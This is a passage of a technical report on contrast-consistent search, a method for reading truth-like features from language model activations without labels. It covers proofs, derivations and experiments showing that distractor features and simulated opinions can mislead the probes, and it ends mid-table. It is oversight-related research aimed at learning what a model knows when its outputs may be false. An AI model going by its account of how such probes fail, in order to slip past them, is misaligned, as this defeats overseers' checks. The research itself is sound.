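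They also sketch a way to identify the false group without using the answers. Suppose the probe puts "Paris is in France" and "Dortmund is in Greece" in different groups. One statement must then be true and the other false, so "Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Greece" must be false. The group the probe puts this longer statement in is the false one. The proposal works only if the model evaluates such combinations and we know what "and" means. If we exchange true and false throughout, "and" behaves exactly as "or" did before, so we could not tell from the pattern alone which of the two words we were looking at.

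### Every labelling of the questions has a perfect probe

The sign is a choice between two readings of one direction. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the loss leaves far more open than this. Their Theorem 1 concerns an arbitrary function h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question. It might assign 1 to questions whose answer is "Yes", to questions with an odd number of letters, or to questions for which a tossed coin came up heads. Define a probe by

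p(xᵢ⁺) = h(qᵢ) and p(xᵢ⁻) = 1 − h(qᵢ)

Both parts of the loss are then zero:

- The consistency loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0.
- The confidence loss is min{h, 1 − h}² = 0, because one of h and 1 − h is always 0.

The averaged prediction is [h + (1 − (1 − h))]/2 = h, so the probe's output for each question is the label assigned by h. Loss cannot fall below zero, so a probe that matches the truth has no advantage over one that matches the coin tosses. For 600 questions there are 2⁶⁰⁰ labellings, about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰, and each has a probe with zero loss.

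Theorem 2 shows that the loss does not favour truth even when the loss is above zero, as it always is in practice. For any probe and any labelling g, there is another probe that reports g on every question and has the same loss. To construct it, we replace both of the original probe's probabilities p by 1 − p wherever its answer disagrees with g, and leave them unchanged elsewhere. Reversing the sign of w and b is the special case in which every answer changes.

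With the loss that Burns and colleagues defined, this is not quite correct. If we flip the earlier probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, we get 0.1 and 0.8:

| | Probabilities | Consistency loss | Original confidence loss | Original total | Symmetrized total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the flip | 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| After the flip | 0.1 and 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

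The original total falls from 0.05 to 0.02 because the confidence loss rewards probabilities near 0 but not those near 1. A probe that had to give the same probability to every text would therefore do best with 0.4, although nothing about the task makes 0.4 better than 0.6. Farquhar and colleagues prove the theorem for a symmetrized confidence loss instead, min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺), 1 − p(x⁻)}², which gives 0.1² = 0.01 in both rows. The correction doesn't weaken their case against the method, because the original loss distinguishes the two probes in the table only through its preference for low probabilities, which has nothing to do with truth.

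### Can a linear probe fit arbitrary labellings?

Both theorems construct a probe by stating its output for each text separately. Trained probes are much more limited, because they must compute every output from the same weights. Perhaps no linear probe can output the coin tosses, which would leave only truth and a few other features. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs do not show that a linear probe can express the arbitrary labellings. In *Discussion challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge*, the online discussion of their paper, they add that the burden of proof should lie with the other side, since nobody has shown why linear probes should find knowledge and not many other things.

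A simple count partly answers the question of which features satisfy contrast-consistent search. The derivation below is original to this report and uses only standard linear algebra. Suppose there are N contrast pairs in a layer of d dimensions, and let uᵢ and vᵢ be the centred activations of the "Yes" and "No" halves of pair i.

1. Centring makes the uᵢ add up to zero, and likewise the vᵢ. The 2N activations therefore span at most 2N − 2 dimensions.
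2. Assume that d is at least 2N − 2 and that the activations have no linear dependencies besides these two. We can then find weights w that give the texts any scores we like, as long as the "Yes" scores add up to zero and the "No" scores add up to zero.
3. Take a labelling that assigns 1 to k questions and 0 to the other N − k, with at least one question in each group. Ask for a score of N − k on each "Yes" text whose question has label 1, and a score of −k on each of the other "Yes" texts. The total is k(N − k) − (N − k)k = 0, as required. Ask for the opposite score on each "No" text, so that these also add up to zero.
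4. Set b to zero and multiply w by a large number t. The two scores in each pair remain opposite, so the probabilities add up to exactly 1 and the consistency loss is zero. As t grows, the probabilities approach 0 and 1, and the confidence loss approaches zero too.

For three questions with labels 1, 1 and 0, the "Yes" scores are 1, 1 and −2, and the "No" scores are −1, −1 and 2. With t = 10, the first "Yes" text gets σ(10) ≈ 0.99995 and the matching "No" text gets 0.00005, so the loss for that pair is about 0.000000002. Step 4 works because the direction of w determines which texts get opposite scores, while the length of w affects only how close the probe's outputs are to 0 or 1, as *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) also points out.

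The only exceptions are the two constant labellings, which give every question the same label. A probe that labels every question 1 must have w · uᵢ + b positive and w · vᵢ + b negative for every pair. Since the w · uᵢ average to zero, the first condition requires b to be positive. The w · vᵢ also average to zero, so the second requires b to be negative.

The result explains why the two-question example about Paris and Dortmund looked simple. With N = 2, only 2² − 2 = 2 labellings are not constant, and both come from the same line, read in opposite directions. A third question, in a layer with at least four dimensions, would allow six labellings, or three different lines. Even with two questions, no choice of line can separate "the answer is Yes" from "the question mentions Paris", because the right answers are "Yes" for Paris and "No" for Dortmund, so both features label the questions identically.

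In a layer of 4,096 dimensions, the argument covers samples of up to 2,049 pairs. A typical training set of Burns and colleagues has 600 questions, each giving one pair. Exact consistency requires w · (uᵢ + vᵢ) = 0 for every pair. Only 599 of these 600 equations are independent, because centring makes the last one follow from the rest. This leaves 4,096 − 599 = 3,497 dimensions of consistent directions. In 2,898 of these dimensions, every training text scores zero. The remaining 599 are enough to produce all 2⁶⁰⁰ − 2 labellings.

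### What happens with larger samples?

If there are more than 2,049 pairs, we can no longer choose all the scores freely, but many labellings still fit. The information theorist Thomas Cover published the relevant count in 1965. Take M points in d dimensions in general position, meaning that no d of them are linearly dependent. The number of ways in which a flat boundary through the origin can divide them into two groups is

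C(M, d) = 2 × [C(M−1, 0) + C(M−1, 1) + … + C(M−1, d−1)]

where each C(M−1, k) in the brackets is the number of ways of choosing k things from M − 1. All 2ᴹ divisions are possible while M is at most d, and exactly half of them when M = 2d.

Each contrast pair contributes two points, so M = 2N. A labelling of the questions specifies the side of the boundary on which each of these points must fall. If the activations pointed in unrelated, random directions, every such specification would have the same chance of being achievable, namely C(2N, d)/2²ᴺ. Centring makes little difference to this chance for labellings that divide the questions fairly evenly. For 4,096 dimensions, the results are roughly as follows:

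| Contrast pairs | Share of labellings that a linear probe can fit |
|---|---|
| up to 2,049 | all but the two constant ones |
| 3,686 | all but fewer than one in 10²⁰ |
| 4,096 | half |
| 4,506 | fewer than one in 10¹⁷ |

The share of labellings that fit drops abruptly, from almost all to almost none, as the number of pairs rises from ten per cent below the number of dimensions to ten per cent above it. But because there are so many labellings, even a tiny share can be a large number. By the same count, the expected number of accidental fits falls below one only at about 18,600 pairs, or four and a half per dimension.

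This matters for the original experiments because Burns and colleagues usually trained on several wordings of each question at once. With an average of nine wordings, 600 questions give about 5,400 pairs. If the activations were random and had 4,096 dimensions, a typical coin-toss labelling of the questions would no longer fit, but we would still expect around 10⁴⁰ of the 2⁶⁰⁰ labellings to fit. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* notes that samples smaller than the number of dimensions are also common in this kind of work.

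Unlike random activations, real ones vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others, so fitting a particular labelling may require enormous weights. The derivation allows weights of any size, but training does not. Burns and colleagues start from random weights of length 1, take 1,000 steps, repeat this ten times and keep the run with the lowest loss. This procedure probably cannot find most of the labellings that a linear probe could fit. The count therefore shows that linearity does not make the condition specific to truth, but it does not show that training will produce an arbitrary labelling.

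### Why detecting an inserted word takes a third feature

Some rival features are much easier to find than a list of coin tosses. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" to half of the questions and "Shed" to the other half, and the search often found a probe that distinguished the two words. This seems impossible at first, as a participant in the online discussion noted, because both halves of a pair contain the same added word. A probe that detected "Banana" would therefore give both halves the same probability, and the consistency loss would be large.

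One of the paper's authors replied that the probe detects a combination of the added word and the answer. It gives a high probability when exactly one of two things is the case: the text contains "Banana", or its answer is "No". Logicians call such a combination an exclusive or, or XOR. To see how a linear probe could read it, suppose that the network uses three coordinates. The first is 1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed", the second is 1 for "Yes" and −1 for "No", and the third is the product of the first two:

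| Added word and answer | Exactly one of "Banana" and "No"? | Activation | Activation after centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana, Yes | yes | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 1) |
| Banana, No | no | (1, −1, −1) | (1, 0, −1) |
| Shed, Yes | no | (−1, 1, −1) | (−1, 0, −1) |
| Shed, No | yes | (−1, −1, 1) | (−1, 0, 1) |

The average of the two "Yes" rows is (0, 1, 0), and the average of the two "No" rows is (0, −1, 0). Centring subtracts these averages, which removes the second coordinate, as intended. The third coordinate averages zero in both groups, so centring leaves it unchanged, and it takes opposite values within each pair, as the search requires. A probe that uses only this coordinate, with a large weight, gives the "Banana" pair probabilities near 1 and 0 and the "Shed" pair probabilities near 0 and 1. The averaged prediction is then about 1 for every "Banana" question and 0 for every "Shed" question,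 so the method detects which word was added.

Without the third coordinate, no linear score could be positive in the first and last rows and negative in the middle two. A linear score on the first two coordinates has the form a × (word) + c × (answer) + b. The scores in the first and last rows add up to 2b, and so do the scores in the middle two, so 2b would have to be both positive and negative.

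More thorough centring would not solve the problem, because truth has the same form as these features, and any step that removed them all would remove truth too. A text in a contrast pair is true when either the right answer to the question is "Yes" or the text ends in "No", but not both. The reply makes the same point about film reviews, where the intended probe combines the review's sentiment with the final word.

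### Do networks contain such combinations?

The explanation requires that the network compute the product of two unrelated features in a form that a linear probe can read. The reply suggests why it might. If a network represents two yes-or-no features and their XOR along three separate directions, later layers can obtain any yes-or-no function of the two features by adding and subtracting. For example, with features a and b that are 0 or 1, "both a and b" equals half of a + b − XOR(a, b). The reply suggests that this pattern is common, but presents this as speculation.

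A small network shows more concretely how XOR can become readable in a network that never learned to compute it. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a network with 100 inputs, of which three were on at a time, to report for every pair of inputs whether both were on. For any two inputs, the neurons fell into four classes, depending on whether each input raised or lowered their activity. A weighted sum of the four classes gives "both on", and other weights give any other function of the two inputs, including XOR. In the simplified version of the network that Newgas analyses, "both on" requires weights of 4 and −4 on the classes. Solving the same equations for XOR gives weights of about 6.7 on two classes and −13.3 on a third. These larger weights imply that the XOR signal is fainter and more sensitive to noise.

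Tests on a language model, Llama-2-13B, also provide direct evidence. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* describes putting "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of statements about cities, some of which contained "not". Linear probes could tell almost perfectly whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present (their XOR), although the model has no obvious use for this information. The probes could still do so after the statements with and without "not" were centred separately, which made "not" itself unreadable. Contrast-consistent search centres the two halves of its contrast pairs in the same way. When the model's weights were shuffled, probes could still read "Alice" and "not" but no longer their XOR, which suggests that the XOR results from something the model has learned.

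One commenter tried to reproduce the finding with a different model and product reviews. Probes for the two separate features were more than 90% accurate, but the XOR probe reached only 75%. A probe for "at least one of the two" would achieve the same accuracy, since that differs from XOR in only one of the four cases. Models therefore seem to make some combinations linearly readable, but we cannot assume they do so for every pair of features in every model.

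### Which rivals survive new questions?

Unlike a probe for the coin-toss labelling, a probe for the added word keeps working on new questions, because the network computes the same combination for every text. The weights that fit the coin tosses depend on accidents of the activations in the sample. A new question has no toss to predict, and the coin-toss probe's two probabilities for it will bear no systematic relation to each other.

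Researchers can test for this without labels by computing the loss on contrast pairs they did not use in training. Suppose a probe with large weights has merely fitted its training pairs and gives each new text a probability near 0 or 1 more or less at random. In about half of the new pairs, both texts will then get nearly the same probability. Each of these pairs has a loss of at least about 1, so the average loss will be at least about 0.5, even if the training loss was almost zero.

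The tests on Llama-2-13B show why such a check is necessary. The researcher used 1,500 statements with "not" and 1,500 without, and trained on 80% of them, or 2,400. The space had 5,120 dimensions, so a linear probe could have fitted almost any labelling of the training statements. The high accuracy is informative only because the researcher measured it on the remaining 20%.

Burns and colleagues also held back 40% of each data set and tested their probes on different tasks, where the probes often remained accurate, so it is very unlikely that the probes had merely memorized a labelling. But testing on new questions of the same kind cannot rule out a rival feature that the network really computes. If every new question also contains "Banana" or "Shed", the probe for the added word will have a low loss on those questions too.

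The number of rivals of this kind is much harder to calculate, because it depends on what the network has learned. The number of dimensions does not limit it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that, under reasonable assumptions about how few features are active at once, the number of features that one layer can store in linearly readable form is exponential in its number of neurons. Not all of these would be serious rivals, because the result relies on each feature being absent from most texts, while the search requires a confident answer for every pair. Suppose that only 6 of 600 questions have some property. Centring makes the scores of the "Yes" texts add up to zero, so the scores of the other 594 must balance those of the 6 and will be, on average, 99 times smaller. A probe could give confident answers for all 600 only if its weights were very large. The most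 serious rivals are therefore properties that divide the questions into two groups of similar size and that the network combines with the answer.

### How closely does this match Newman's argument?

Farquhar and colleagues do not mention Newman, but Theorem 1 makes the same move as his proof. Newman takes a pattern from a map and defines a relation among the objects by copying the pattern onto them. Theorem 1 takes a labelling of the questions and defines a probe by copying the labels onto the pairs. In both cases, the definition guarantees that the result satisfies the description. The other parts of the two arguments correspond as follows:

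| Newman's argument | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|
| The objects in a collection | The texts in the contrast pairs |
| The structure W | Confident and opposite values within every pair |
| "Some relation has the structure W" | "Some probe has a loss near zero" |
| Matching the objects with the dots in any order | Labelling the questions in any way |
| Enough objects for the pattern | Enough dimensions for the number of pairs |
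| A fictitious relation, which is only a list of pairs | A labelling that fits only the sample |
| A real but unimportant relation, such as having names from different alphabets | A feature that also fits new questions, such as the added word |
| The relation that the physicist means | Truth |

The last three rows show that excluding arbitrary lists is not enough, because features that the network really computes can meet the search's condition just as labellings of a sample can. Linearity has the same role here as naturalness in the replies to Newman. It restricts the candidates but may leave more than one.

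The match fails in three places. First, the search is not purely structural. It uses our knowledge of which texts form a pair, and this rules out many features. For instance, a probe that detects only the topic of a question fails because it gives both texts in a pair the same value.

Newman's statement is true of any collection with enough members, but the corresponding statement, that some linear probe fits the contrast pairs, can be false. If a probe fits far more pairs than there are dimensions, or has a low loss on new pairs, that is evidence that the network computes something that flips with the answer. The result is then no longer trivial, but the other half of Newman's problem remains, because this evidence does not show which feature the probe has found.

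The third difference is more encouraging for the search. All the relations that Newman constructs share the whole of the structure W, so no further statement about that structure can distinguish them. The features that satisfy the search's condition have much less in common. Truth and the added word both flip within every pair, but they divide the questions differently, and they may behave differently when texts combine several statements or when one statement implies another. A condition that covered more of the logical behaviour of truth could therefore exclude rivals that satisfy a condition on negation alone.

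## Which feature does the search find in practice?

Contrast-consistent search tends to find whichever feature differs most strongly between the two halves of the contrast pairs. On many standard data sets, this feature matches truth well. When researchers add a more prominent feature to the texts, the search often finds that one instead.

### The first results

Burns and colleagues tested the method on six language models and ten data sets, with tasks such as judging film reviews, sorting texts by topic and completing stories. They compared it with the model's own answer, whichever of the two it rated more probable, and with a supervised probe. Because models often give the same answer too often, the researchers calibrated the model's own answers by adjusting the threshold until each answer came out half the time. The supervised probe gives a rough upper limit on what a linear probe can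 read from the activations. The table shows the percentage of correct answers and includes a simpler unsupervised method, principal component analysis (PCA), explained below.

| Model | Model's own answers, calibrated | CCS | PCA | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 65.7 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 60.8 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 84.6 |
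| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 78.8 | 89.8 |
| Mean | 67.2 | 71.2 | 70.1 | 83.7 |

The averages leave out the sixth model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten data sets. CCS beat the models' own answers by four points on average, but by just under two points without T5. Its accuracy also varied less with the wording of the questions, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points, against 6.1 for the models' own answers.

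Burns and colleagues wanted a method that works even when a model's output is false, so they tried to mislead the models. They put a series of wrongly answered questions before each question, expecting the models to continue the pattern. UnifiedQA's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. This evidence is encouraging but narrow. The quality of the other models' answers mostly stayed the same, so they provided no test. Burns and colleagues also found that correctly answered questions had a similar effect, and suspected that the unfamiliar format had caused the drop. The result also depended on where they read the activations. CCS was robust in UnifiedQA's encoder, which processes the question, but its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5% in the decoder, which produces the answer.

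### What happens when researchers add a rival?

To test whether the search would find truth or some other feature, Farquhar and colleagues added a second feature, unrelated to the right answer, to the prompts. They mainly used Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, and repeated the tests on T5-11B and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. For each method they trained 50 probes from different random seeds and reported all of them, whereas Burns and colleagues had kept only the run with the lowest loss.

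In the experiment with "Banana" and "Shed", the texts were film reviews and the task was to tell positive from negative ones. On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods did well without the added words, but their accuracy fell to chance (50%) with them. A substantial number of the CCS probes distinguished the two words perfectly, and PCA also detected the words with high accuracy. A supervised probe still worked well, so the model still contained the information about the reviews, but the added words were more prominent. On a topic-classification data set, where the right answer stood out more than the added word, PCA found the right answer, while CCS sometimes found the right answer and sometimes the word.

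A second experiment replaced "Banana" with an opinion, which is more common in real texts. Each prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. It then gave a review, followed by a randomly chosen opinion ("Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative"), and ended with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative". On Chinchilla and T5-11B, most probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment after a single mention of her opinion. On T5-FLAN-XXL, the opinion had to be repeated several times, perhaps because of the model's extra training.

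Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have detected only whether two words in the prompt are the same, which is a simpler explanation than that they found Alice's beliefs. The prompt contains "positive" or "negative" twice, once in Alice's opinion and once at the end. In each pair, the two words match in the half that ends with Alice's opinion and differ in the other half. A probe that detects only this match therefore meets the consistency condition in every pair, and its answers coincide with Alice's opinion even if the model doesn't represent anybody's beliefs.

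### An opinion that the prompt only implies

A third experiment removed the repeated word. The task was to choose which of two topics a text was about. Worked examples at the start of the prompt showed Alice choosing correctly, except when the right topic was "company", which Alice avoided because she disliked capitalism. The prompt did not give Alice's choice for the final text, and half of the final texts were about companies. The researchers used only the other half to decide which end of each probe meant "true". A probe that gave Alice's answers would therefore be accurate on other topics and wrong about companies.

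Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla did this, although all the probes had the same training data and differed only in their starting weights. PCA remained accurate on both halves, as did the probes on T5-FLAN-XXL. On T5-11B, the probes mostly learned to separate companies from all other topics.

Word matching can't explain the result on Chinchilla, but the result doesn't prove that the probes found a belief. The final sentence had the form 'Alice says "Choice 1"', and according to the examples, Alice would avoid "company" again. A probe that detected whether the sentence ended as the model predicted would behave the same way. A language model is trained to predict the next word, so it might well represent whether its prediction was right.

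In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) could not reproduce the effect on three smaller models. On Mistral-7B, none of their CCS probes gave Alice's answers about companies, and most were highly accurate, even though the examples lowered the model's own accuracy on these questions from 96% to 39%. This supports the search better than the misleading prompts of Burns and colleagues do, because here the model's output clearly changed while most probes stayed accurate. Laurito and colleagues think the difference from Chinchilla is most likely due to size, since Chinchilla has ten times as many parameters and may represent Alice's opinion more distinctly. If so, the problem could get worse as models grow, but the two models differ in more than size.

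Farquhar and his co-authors also tried to find the beliefs of political groups. They wrote statements implying a political stance associated with certain mistaken beliefs, then checked whether the search found those beliefs. It produced inconsistent probes with low accuracy. They could not tell whether the model was too weak to detect the pattern, their code had a bug, or there was no stable feature to find. Most of them still thought the underlying idea was very likely correct. The experiments don't show how often the search finds the beliefs of a simulated person.

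### Does the wording of the question matter?

The experiments described so far used a rival feature planted on purpose. Farquhar and colleagues also compared three prompts that a researcher might choose for ordinary reasons, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The default prompt gave a question and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was true or false. The second began with an instruction to take each question literally and avoid common myths. The third said that the same instruction had been given to a Professor Smith. On Chinchilla, accuracy was poor with the default prompt and better with the other two, especially with PCA.

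A similar test by Laurito and colleagues counts against the possible defence that the instructions made the model process truth more thoroughly, giving the probe more to find. They tested Mistral-7B on CommonClaim, a collection of true and false statements, instead of TruthfulQA. They considered many TruthfulQA questions ambiguous, and their own results on it varied too much to interpret.

| Method | Default | Literal | Professor |
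|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 66% | 73% | 76% |
| PCA | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| Supervised probe | 81% | 81% | 81% |

The supervised probe was equally accurate with every prompt, so a linear probe could separate true from false answers just as well under the default wording. But the prompt affected how easily an unsupervised method could find that separation. Someone without the right answers could not know which of the three prompts to prefer.

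### Where does the accuracy come from?

If the search worked because truth is consistent under negation, a method that doesn't use this fact should do much worse. PCA is such a method. It finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. Burns and colleagues took the difference between the two centred activations in each pair, applied PCA to these differences, and answered each question by the sign of its score along that direction. As the first table shows, this was 70.1% accurate on average, about 98% of CCS's accuracy.

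Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods also tend to give the same answers. Two independent methods that were each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of questions (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and the actual agreement was higher than a baseline calculated this way in every case they tested. Some of the extra agreement could arise because certain questions are hard for any method. The fact that PCA and CCS both switched to the added words and to Alice's stated opinion is stronger evidence that the methods are similar. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that the consistency condition contributes little, and that CCS's results come mostly from contrast pairs and standard unsupervised learning.

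PCA does not ignore consistency as completely as this suggests, however. Let s⁺ and s⁻ be the scores of the two halves of a pair along some direction. Centring makes each average zero, so the variance of the difference, which PCA maximizes, is

average of (s⁺ − s⁻)² = average of (s⁺)² + average of (s⁻)² − 2 × average of (s⁺s⁻)

As Laurito and colleagues explain, the first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the total when the scores have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. PCA and CCS therefore both favor confidence and consistency, but weigh them differently. A pair with scores of 3 and −3 contributes 36 to the PCA total. A pair with scores of 10 and 2 contributes 64, although a probe with these scores would classify both halves as true.

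Schouten and Bloem, in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, measured what each part of the CCS loss contributes by removing the other. They trained 30 probes from different starting weights on activations from the middle of Llama-2-7b, and obtained these mean accuracies:

| Data set | Full loss | Confidence loss only | Consistency loss only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100% | 100% | 66% |
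| Spanish–English translations | 99% | 96% | 64% |
| Cities | 99% | 98% | 70% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 94% | 67% |
| IMDb film reviews | 87% | 81% | 60% |

The confidence loss alone did almost as well as the full loss, while the consistency loss alone did little better than an untrained probe might. Schouten and Bloem showed that the consistency loss did poorly not just because its probes answered 0.5 to everything. When they fixed the length of the weights and excluded directions in which the training activations do not vary at all, accuracy hardly improved.

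Along directions where the activations vary very little, all scores are close to zero, so the two scores in a pair add up to nearly zero whatever the texts mean. The consistency loss can't distinguish this from a real opposition. The confidence loss requires scores far from zero, so it pushes the probe towards directions with high variance, which PCA also selects. The combined loss therefore selects in large part for salience.

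Consistency still matters in some cases. The results in the table use the activation at the answer word. When Schouten and Bloem used the activation at the full stop after it, PCA fell to 56% on comparisons, 51% on cities and 53% on Amazon reviews, while the typical CCS probe stayed at 92%, 98% and 93%. The direction of greatest variance evidently did not separate true from false, and the consistency loss kept the search from settling on that direction. They suggest replacing the two losses with a single measure of how small the sum of the two scores in a pair is relative to the scores themselves. Standard algebra gives the best direction by this measure directly, without random starting weights, and that direction was about as accurate as CCS.

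Even a method that weighs the two requirements better may still choose a rival such as the added word, which meets both.

### Do several accurate probes mean several features?

Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, tested whether the direction that CCS finds is the only accurate one. Roger trained one probe, then a second with its direction constrained to be at right angles to the first, then a third at right angles to both, and so on. Accuracy declined only slightly over 20 such probes on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, for data sets on which a supervised probe was at least 90% accurate. On UnifiedQA, the first probe was 92% accurate and the second was 91% accurate. Roger took this as evidence of many truth-like features, which would make it hard to find the one that corresponds to the model's beliefs.

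A developer of CCS replied that 20 directions may amount to a single feature. Suppose every true text has the activation (1, 1, …, 1) and every false text (−1, −1, …, −1). Each coordinate separates the two groups perfectly, so with 20 coordinates there are 20 accurate probes at right angles to one another. But they all give the same answers, and the groups differ in only one way. Someone who wants answers only needs to know whether the probes classify new texts differently.

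Another result in Roger's post seems to support this reply. Removing the one direction that joins the average true text to the average false text lowered the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes to about 50%. But another participant in the discussion showed with artificial data that the same step can make linear classifiers fail even when two separate coordinates each predict the label. The step removes the combined difference between the groups, whether one feature or several produce it, so the result doesn't show how many features there are. A better test would compare the probes' answers on texts where truth and its likely alternatives give different labels.

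Accurate probes are also less remarkable than they appear. Roger found that probes with random weights averaged 75% on some of the easier data sets. One reason is that researchers score each probe's answers both as given and reversed, then keep the better result, which guarantees at least 50%. Another reason is that when true and false texts lie far apart, many directions partly separate them. CCS was still clearly better, reaching about 95% in these cases by the developer's estimate.

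The probes did worse on new pairs, where Roger found that their loss was sometimes above 0.2, the loss of a probe that gives every text a probability of 0.4. They often rated both halves of a new pair as true, or both as false, with high confidence. They could still answer correctly, because the answer depends only on which half gets the higher probability, but their outputs can hardly be the model's estimates of how likely each text is to be true.

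Inaccurate probes are more direct evidence of rival features. As Farquhar and colleagues report, the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found that CCS sometimes learned features uncorrelated with truth. They argued that consistency alone cannot guarantee that a probe identifies truth.

### Can we remove the rivals before searching?

If a prominent rival misleads the search, one remedy is to remove it from the activations first. Laurito and colleagues developed a way to do this without labels, called cluster normalization:

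1. Average the two activations in each contrast pair. The average keeps what the two texts have in common, such as the word "Banana", while the final answer and the truth value should cancel out.
2. Use a clustering algorithm to put pairs with similar averages into groups.
3. Centre the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts separately within each group, instead of across the whole data set. The method also rescales the activations within each group.
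4. Train the probe on the results.

The example with three coordinates in the last section shows why this works. Among the "Banana" pairs, the third coordinate, which misled the search, depends only on the final answer, so if the clustering puts these pairs in their own group, centring makes that coordinate zero. The same happens in the "Shed" group, which removes the rival feature. The truth feature remains because each group contains both questions whose answer is "Yes" and questions whose answer is "No".

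The gains on Mistral-7B were large for CCS, though the probes remained less accurate than supervised ones:

| Experiment and method | Ordinary centring | Cluster normalization | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words, CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random words, PCA | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion, CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's stated opinion, PCA | 68% | 69% | 85% |

These are averages over 50 probes, tested on questions held back from training. Laurito and colleagues applied only ordinary centring to the test questions, so the test activations still contained the rival feature. The method also usually helped on the five other models, but it made the probes worse on Phi-2 in the experiment with Alice's opinion.

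Cluster normalization did not change the effect of prompt wording. Laurito and colleagues suggest this is because there was no distracting feature to remove, and they acknowledge that their method does not separate a model's own knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

This limit follows from the procedure. Centring removes a rival feature that has the same value for every text in a group with the same ending, "Yes" or "No". Suppose the clustering correctly separates texts about companies from the others. Among the company texts, the right choice is sometimes the first and sometimes the second, and Alice always makes the opposite choice. The correct answer and Alice's implied opinion therefore vary within the group in the same way, and centring removes neither. The method excludes rivals that combine the answer with some prominent property of the question, but not rivals that vary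 from question to question within a group even among texts with the same ending.

### How stable are the results on newer models?

Later tests suggest that the data set matters at least as much as the model. Schouten and Bloem found almost no variation between their 30 probes on comparisons, cities and product reviews, but on other data sets the starting weights made a large difference. On SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy at the answer word averaged 71%, with a standard deviation of 14 points. It averaged 59% on COPA and 54% on RTE, two other reasoning data sets. Schouten and Bloem conclude from their algebraic version of the search that the unreliable data sets are those whose contrast pairs do not isolate a single feature. The many-realizers problem therefore appears even when nobody has deliberately added a competing feature.

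A researcher who gets unstable results can at least tell that something is wrong. But stable results can also be wrong, as in the experiment with Alice's stated opinion, where the CCS probes on Chinchilla agreed with one another but were wrong about the reviews.

The search can also be affected by how often each answer is right. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* notes that Burns and colleagues always used training sets in which the two answers were right equally often, and reports that an imbalance can prevent the search from working. The effect of centring explains why. Suppose that a truth coordinate is 1 for true texts and −1 for false ones. The difference between the "Yes" and "No" halves is then 2 when the right answer is "Yes" and −2 when it is "No". If each answer is right half the time, these differences have a variance of 4. If "Yes"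 is right 90% of the time, their average is 1.6, and centring leaves differences of 0.4 and −3.6, with a variance of 0.9 × 0.4² + 0.1 × 3.6² = 1.44. A rival feature that divides the questions evenly keeps its full variance of 4, so it becomes much more prominent by comparison. To prevent this, a researcher would need to know how often each answer is right, which is information about the labels.

In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) applied CCS to 16 models, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, to test whether it separates harmful statements from safe ones, for example "Women are too emotional to lead" from "Women are effective leaders in many fields". They made each contrast pair by adding "Yes" and "No" to a statement, and trained probes at every layer. In models with at least two billion parameters, the probes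 reached 75% accuracy in 28% of layers, compared with 1.6% of layers in smaller models. Models trained to follow instructions did better than those that were not.

Sadiekh and colleagues included some pairs of statements that differed only by the word "not". As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". Their measures of how consistently a probe treated opposite statements changed sharply, but changed much less when they reworded the statements. The probes therefore responded to negation and not just to an extra word. But the control can't show which concept the probes detected, because the safe statement in a pair is usually also the true one and the one most people would approve of. Each reported figure is an average over ten training runs, so the study also doesn't show whether different starting weights would lead to different features.

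## Would richer consistency conditions leave only one feature?

Richer consistency conditions would not leave only one feature. A condition that covers all of logic excludes most of the labellings that satisfy a condition on negation, but any consistent set of beliefs still meets it, even if the beliefs are false. Some newer methods do much better than contrast-consistent search without using labels, but mainly because of how the model already interprets prompts.

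### How far can logic narrow the field?

The statements "Paris is in France" (A), "Dortmund is in Greece" (B) and "Vienna is on the Danube" (C) are logically independent. Each can be true or false, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, or possible worlds. With "and", "or" and "not" we can build further statements, such as "A and not B". We count two statements as the same proposition if they are true in exactly the same worlds, so each proposition corresponds to a set of worlds. There are 2⁸ = 256 sets of these eight worlds, so the three statements generate 256 propositions.

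Suppose that a feature labels each of these propositions "true" or "false". The number of possible labellings depends on what we require of them:

| Requirement | Labellings that meet it |
|---|---|
| None | 2²⁵⁶, about 10⁷⁷ |
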